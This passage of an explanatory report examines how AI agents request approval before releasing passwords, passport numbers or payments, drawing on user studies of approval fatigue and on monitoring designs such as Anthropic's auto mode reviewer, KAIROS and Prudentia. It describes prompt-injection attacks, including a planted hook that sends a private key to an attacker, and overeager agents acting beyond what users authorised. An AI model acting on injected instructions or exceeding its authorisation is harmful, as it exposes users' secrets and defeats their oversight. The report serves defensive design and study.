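| Looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges | 76.6% |
| Looking harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The interviews suggest why people skim. One participant said that reading every request defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything. A third worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring when the requests kept looking alike. Some also paid less attention when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and this may have affected Anthropic's testers too.

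These answers are self-reported and probably make respondents seem more careful than they are. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, but even fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about one in six dangerous commands. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups differ and a person can read a command carefully without noticing the danger.

Of the practitioners surveyed, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information. But 98.1% were more willing to grant permission if the agent could only read. Reading a secret is often the dangerous step, because it puts the secret into the model's context. A request to read a settings file looks harmless and may not mention that the file contains a live password, so someone who would refuse to hand over a password could easily approve the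 request.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A system that learned from a tired user's clicks might infer that the user wants it to release their address to every buyer, when the user may only have wanted to get through the requests.

Repeated approvals can reflect justified trust as well as fatigue, and the two are hard to separate. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked at people reviewing code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments, which suggests that they were also inspecting the code less. The study couldn't rule out that some of this was reasonable, since an agent that keeps doing good work earns some trust.

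### What phones and browsers showed earlier

The same problem appeared on phones when Android still listed an app's permissions at installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and observed others in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions, and 3% of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Many users didn't understand what they were approving, and they weren't facing dozens of prompts an hour, so fatigue was probably not the only cause.

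Browser warnings had more mixed results. *Alice in Warningland*, a study of more than 25 million real warnings, found that users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections (WeLiveSecurity, 2013). The researchers said the Chrome figure could mean that users were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was annoying them with invalid ones. Claude Code's 97% approval rate is ambiguous in the same way. The Firefox result shows that people will stop for some warnings, even in the middle of something else.

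### Prompts that name an amount or private data

Yan's experiment is the most relevant to just-in-time release because its prompts described purchases and private data in plain language. The 113 participants, who worked outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group got a prompt for every action, while a second saw only the ten that a model passed to them. People in the third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 prompts. The table shows how often people approved five of the seven unrequested actions when a prompt appeared.

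| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Model reviewed first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

People in the first group were much more willing to let the agent make a phone call than to let it spend $12 or read their messages. Of the actions the task required, 94.1% went ahead, so people weren't refusing everything. This suggests that people can tell a reasonable request from an unreasonable one when the prompt states an amount or a type of data, although about a third still approved the unreasonable ones.

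The group that saw the most prompts also refused the most, the opposite of the pattern expected from approval fatigue. But eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The figures for the third group are also high partly because people who had banned an action never saw a prompt for it.

That doesn't explain the whole difference. For private messages, ten of the 35 people in the third group had banned access and two had allowed it in advance. Across all 35, the agent read the messages for 19 people, or 54%, which is still well above 35%. Yan's study can't show why, but people who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk.

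People's stated limits also did not reliably predict what they approved. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants which kinds of action they would never want an agent to take. People in the third group later saw prompts for 56 unrequested actions of kinds they had ruled out, and they approved 24. The practitioners who said they would never share sensitive data might approve requests for it just as often.

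Hossain and colleagues tested requests whose danger lay in an earlier step. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, and 24.2% when it also gave the user's original instructions and explained the combined effect of the steps. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

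Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop from organising them could be due to chance. For a passport number, the prompt might need to show whose booking the form belongs to as well as which airline will receive it.

Both experiments make the task easier than real life in one respect, because bad requests are common in them. Half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe, and seven of Yan's 18 went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People who keep seeing bad requests have more reason to stay alert than someone whose agent has behaved well for months.

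People can also miss problems when they face few prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) asked 300 people to compare messages they had written with an agent's drafts. Because many preferred the agent's draft or thought both were fine, harmful disclosure of personal information rose from 15.7% to 55.0%. People may overlook the personal information in a message when it is well written.

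No published experiment appears to have put a rare password request among dozens of routine prompts and measured how many people rejected it. The request might stand out, especially if it comes from a password manager in its own window and names the website. 1Password also requires a fingerprint, which makes the user pause. But a fingerprint only proves who approved the request, and someone who unlocks a phone that way all day can approve it without reading the screen.

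## How can the waiting be reduced, and what does each way give up?

If the user is away, a six-minute flight booking can take 86 minutes, because the agent stops four times and waits 20 minutes each time. Faster checks barely help. An agent saves more time by needing a person less often, or by doing other work while it waits. But fewer prompts usually mean that some releases happen without anyone reviewing them at the time.

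### One approval for the whole booking

The agent could ask once, after it has compared fares, and show the user every release it expects to need:

| Value | Recipient | Limit in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The airline's login page | This session |
| Passport number | The passenger form for Tuesday's flight, in the user's name | One use |
| Home address | The airline's billing form | One use |
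| Card | The airline | One payment of up to €240 |

If the user approves, each row becomes a grant. Before each release, ordinary software compares the agent's request with the corresponding row and supplies the value only if the two match. The user still takes 20 minutes to answer, but the agent waits once instead of four times, so the booking takes 26 minutes. If the agent asked before the user left, it would hardly wait at all. But it wouldn't yet know the flight or the fare, so the user would have to approve looser limits.

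Suppose the fare rises to €255 before the user answers. Unless the user set a higher spending limit, the payment no longer fits the plan, so the agent has to ask again and the booking takes 46 minutes. If the seat sells out and only a partner airline has one left, the recipient is wrong in all four rows and the user has to approve a new plan. The new plan should cancel the old grants, or the agent could send the passport number to both airlines. Each revision adds 20 minutes, so by the third revision the plan is no faster than separate prompts.

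The user waits less but gives up seeing the later steps. A hostile page that misleads the agent after the approval can't change the recipient or the amount, but it can exploit anything the plan leaves open. If the agent read the hostile page before it wrote the plan, the plan may already contain the attack, and the user could approve it with a single click.

Deciding in advance also worked badly for the people in Yan's experiment who wrote their own rules. They saw fewer prompts than the group that had to approve every action, but their total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably lower. The share of actions they blocked among those that went beyond the user's request was also 20.1 percentage points lower.

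The rules decided few actions in advance because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules covered broad categories such as spending money, which are hard to answer with a firm yes or no. A plan that names one airline and one amount is easier to decide on in advance, so it might work better than Yan's rules.

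### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also learn to predict a user's answers and skip the request when its confidence is high. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested this in 2025 with 205 people in the United States. Each person imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel-booking service. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it.

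The researchers then built a two-part predictor. A language model read the user's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. A recommendation program, like those that suggest films, added the likely answers of people who had made similar choices. The researchers tested it only on questions whose answers it had not been given.

The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused, and refused 14.8% of those that users had granted. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it then covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. At that rate, about three of the four prompts in the flight booking would remain:

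$$T \approx 6 + 4 \times 0.741 \times 20 \approx 65 \text{ minutes}$$

Even 65 minutes is probably optimistic, because the booking needs the kinds of data that are hardest to predict.

| Type of data | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 100% |
| Travel destination | 95.5% |
| Driver's licence number | 71.4% |
| Personal identification numbers | 61.9% |
| Payment details | 59.1% |

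People disagreed most about account credentials, splitting almost evenly between sharing and refusing, followed closely by passport documents. Other users' answers are therefore a poor guide to what a particular user wants. With payment details, the predictor's errors were mostly refusals. It refused 87.5% of the requests that users had allowed, which causes delay but doesn't expose private data.

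The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because users had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data. A program that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time, although it would also have released everything users wanted to withhold. The predictor was right only 66.9% of the time for a user with no history, but its accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points once it had the user's decisions on one to four earlier tasks.

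A more serious problem is that the predictor's accuracy figures cover only "always" and "never" answers. On average, people chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so in more than half of cases they wanted to be asked again.

Correctly predicting a user's choice can also repeat the user's mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A system that predicted their choices perfectly would share the data in those cases too, without giving them another chance to notice that the tool didn't need it.

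### How auto mode checks an action

In Anthropic's auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, a model judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user's instructions cover it, without trying to imitate a particular user. Actions that the user's own narrow rules allow skip this review. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the review too.

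The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because hostile text usually arrives there. If text on a web page leads the agent to send a password to a strange address, the reviewer can judge, without reading the page, that the user never asked for this. A separate program scans incoming pages and files and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injected instruction.

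When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry rather than a 20-minute wait. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

Anthropic's figures from March show what the reviewer's second stage, the longer reasoning about flagged actions, gains and loses:

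| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then longer reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Overeager actions are attempts by the agent to help that go beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removed nearly all the mistaken blocks, but it also let harmful actions through more often. The 17% figure is imprecise because the test included only 52 overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A reviewer might make the same error with "Book the flight" by treating it as consent to give the passport number to any site that sells tickets.

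Auto mode has stricter rules for secrets. It blocks an agent from searching the computer for other keys after a login error. It is also designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since March. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, all 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode failed. The reviewer accounts for little of that result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks off.

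*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is Anthropic's own figure for all use of Claude Code. It measures the time between interruptions, not how quickly tasks finish, and that time would increase even if the reviewer approved everything.

Some customers in the article still make certain decisions themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live systems. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A rule like that would have held the message that gave Matt Robb's address to the keyboard buyer for review.

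On 22 October 2026, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published safety data, including the study with 1,053 testers, comes from Claude Code, so there is much less evidence about how well the reviewer handles, for example, a passport number on an airline's form.

Passwords are still an exception. 1Password for Claude requires a person to approve a login in every new agent session, because auto mode controls what Claude may do, not what 1Password may release. Even if a reviewer approved everything else in the flight booking, it would still wait 20 minutes at the login page if the user was away. In return, a model that misjudges whether the user has consented can't release the password by itself.

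### Working while a decision is pending

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a monitor that sometimes lets the agent carry on before anyone has decided whether to allow an action. The agent runs inside an isolated virtual machine, and every file change and network request must pass through the monitor outside it. Fixed rules list the trusted sources, the sensitive data and who may receive it. The monitor releases an action if the rules support it, refuses it if a rule forbids it, and otherwise defers it to a reviewer, which can be a model or a person.

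What happens to a deferred action depends on its type:

- **File changes.** The monitor writes the change to a separate copy that only the agent uses. It merges the copy into the real files after an approval and discards it after a refusal.
- **Requests that need only an acknowledgement.** The monitor holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply, so that it can continue.
- **Requests whose answer the agent needs.** The agent waits, because no stand-in could replace the real answer.

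Waiting can also improve the decision. In one example, an attacker's guide tells a coding agent to install a hook that runs whenever the agent saves its work. Many hooks are harmless, so the rules aren't enough to decide whether to allow this one, and the monitor stages the change. When the agent later saves its work, the hook tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The monitor blocks the request, and the reviewer, who now has good evidence against the hook, discards it. A reviewer deciding when the hook was first installed would have had much less evidence.

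Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused everything the rules couldn't approve completed only 42.7% of those tasks and didn't stop measurably more attacks. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, not counting the reviewer's time.

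Kairos did worse when later steps depended on a held action. In a second set of more open-ended tasks, agents under attack kept 90% of their usual performance if they continued past one held action, but only 62% if they continued past two or more. The prototype can also keep only one group of changes pending, so another action that needs holding forces a decision on the first group. A language model made all the decisions in these tests, so they don't show how well an agent would perform if a person took 20 minutes to decide.

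This approach would save little time within the flight booking, because the agent needs the airline's real reply at each step. If the monitor returned a stand-in reply to the passenger form, the agent might try to pay for a booking that didn't exist. But if the agent also had ten minutes of hotel research to do, and there was only one prompt, which the user took 20 minutes to answer, it could do the research during the wait and finish both jobs in 26 minutes instead of 36.

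Rollback works only on things the monitor controls. The monitor can discard a draft that contains the user's passport number, but once the airline has received the number, nothing on the user's side can remove it from the airline's servers and backups. Kairos therefore holds a request before it is sent.

The model context causes a similar problem because Kairos can't roll it back. After a refusal, the monitor can only tell the agent that the action never happened. If the agent had read the passport number to prepare the form, the number would still be in its context. A staged form should therefore contain a placeholder, and the vault should supply the real number only after approval.

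### Planning for fewer prompts

An agent can also choose a route through the task that triggers fewer prompts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called Prudentia that does this. Prudentia builds on FIDES, an earlier system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted text, such as an email from a stranger, inside a variable. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text.

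FIDES lets the model take important actions without a person's approval as long as it has read only trusted text, because hidden instructions can't have influenced its choices. After the model opens untrusted text, these actions generally need approval. The model isn't given these rules, so it may open untrusted text it doesn't need and trigger approval requests for the rest of the task.

Prudentia explains the rules to the model. Before opening an untrusted text, the model must justify doing so and list the actions it plans to take next. It may find that it can do the task without the text, or that it has no important actions left to take. If it does need the text, it can ask the user to endorse the text, which means marking it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, endorsing the email lets the user answer one prompt instead of approving ten actions.

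Kolluri and colleagues also tested their agent on AgentDojo. The table shows how many tasks each design, using OpenAI's o3-mini model, completed without any approval.

| Design | Tasks completed without a person |
|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 24.3% |
| Labels data but doesn't hide it | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all its completed tasks, and FIDES needed 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. In a second set of tests, the agent had to comment or vote on posts on simulated websites. Prudentia needed no approvals there, and no attack succeeded. Those tasks suited it well because the agent could comment or vote without reading what other people had written.

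No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the prompts a person would have received, and assumed that this person would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. Real users are much less reliable. An endorsement also makes a mistake more harmful. If the email contains a hidden eleventh job, the user's single approval lets the agent do that job too.

Kolluri and colleagues considered a similar shortcut, letting the user mark private data as free to share, but decided against it. They argue that the right decision depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each release instead of giving blanket permission. This argument also applies to approving the whole flight booking at once, although a plan that allows one use of the passport number at one airline is much narrower than blanket permission.

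In the flight booking, the agent could also avoid a wait by signing in before it compares fares, when the user is probably still at the screen and can approve the login at once. But the airline account would then be open while the agent reads unfamiliar fare pages, which is when it is most likely to encounter a hidden instruction.

### Comparing six permission designs

Most of these studies test one remedy against an agent with no protection or against a few similar remedies. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways of involving the user. One part runs an agent with interchangeable permission designs, and the other tests the designs automatically. The researchers tried six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts.

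The researchers concluded that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help could reduce the mental effort of each decision. But they also concluded that designers have to allow for permission fatigue, and that no design did best in every situation.

Brigham and colleagues illustrate why the user's input can matter so much with the example of an agent that manages an inbox. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. An automatic reviewer would have to guess, and a system that predicts the user's answers may have no similar cases to learn from.

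One of the six designs turns a single decision into a broader rule, like clicking "always allow". Yan notes that in the Janus tests, a rule that suited one case could be wrong for a later one. For example, if the user approved sending the reunion details to a cousin, a rule letting the agent share family plans with anyone who asked would go too far.

Simulated users let researchers test all six designs on the same requests, which would be expensive with real people. But they become tired or careless only in the ways the researchers programmed, so the comparison is better evidence about how the designs respond to a given kind of user than about how real users would behave. The comparison does suggest that a single setting for every release is a poor choice. A reviewer might be enough for a fare search that needs no sensitive values, while the user approves the passport number and the payment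 in one specific plan.
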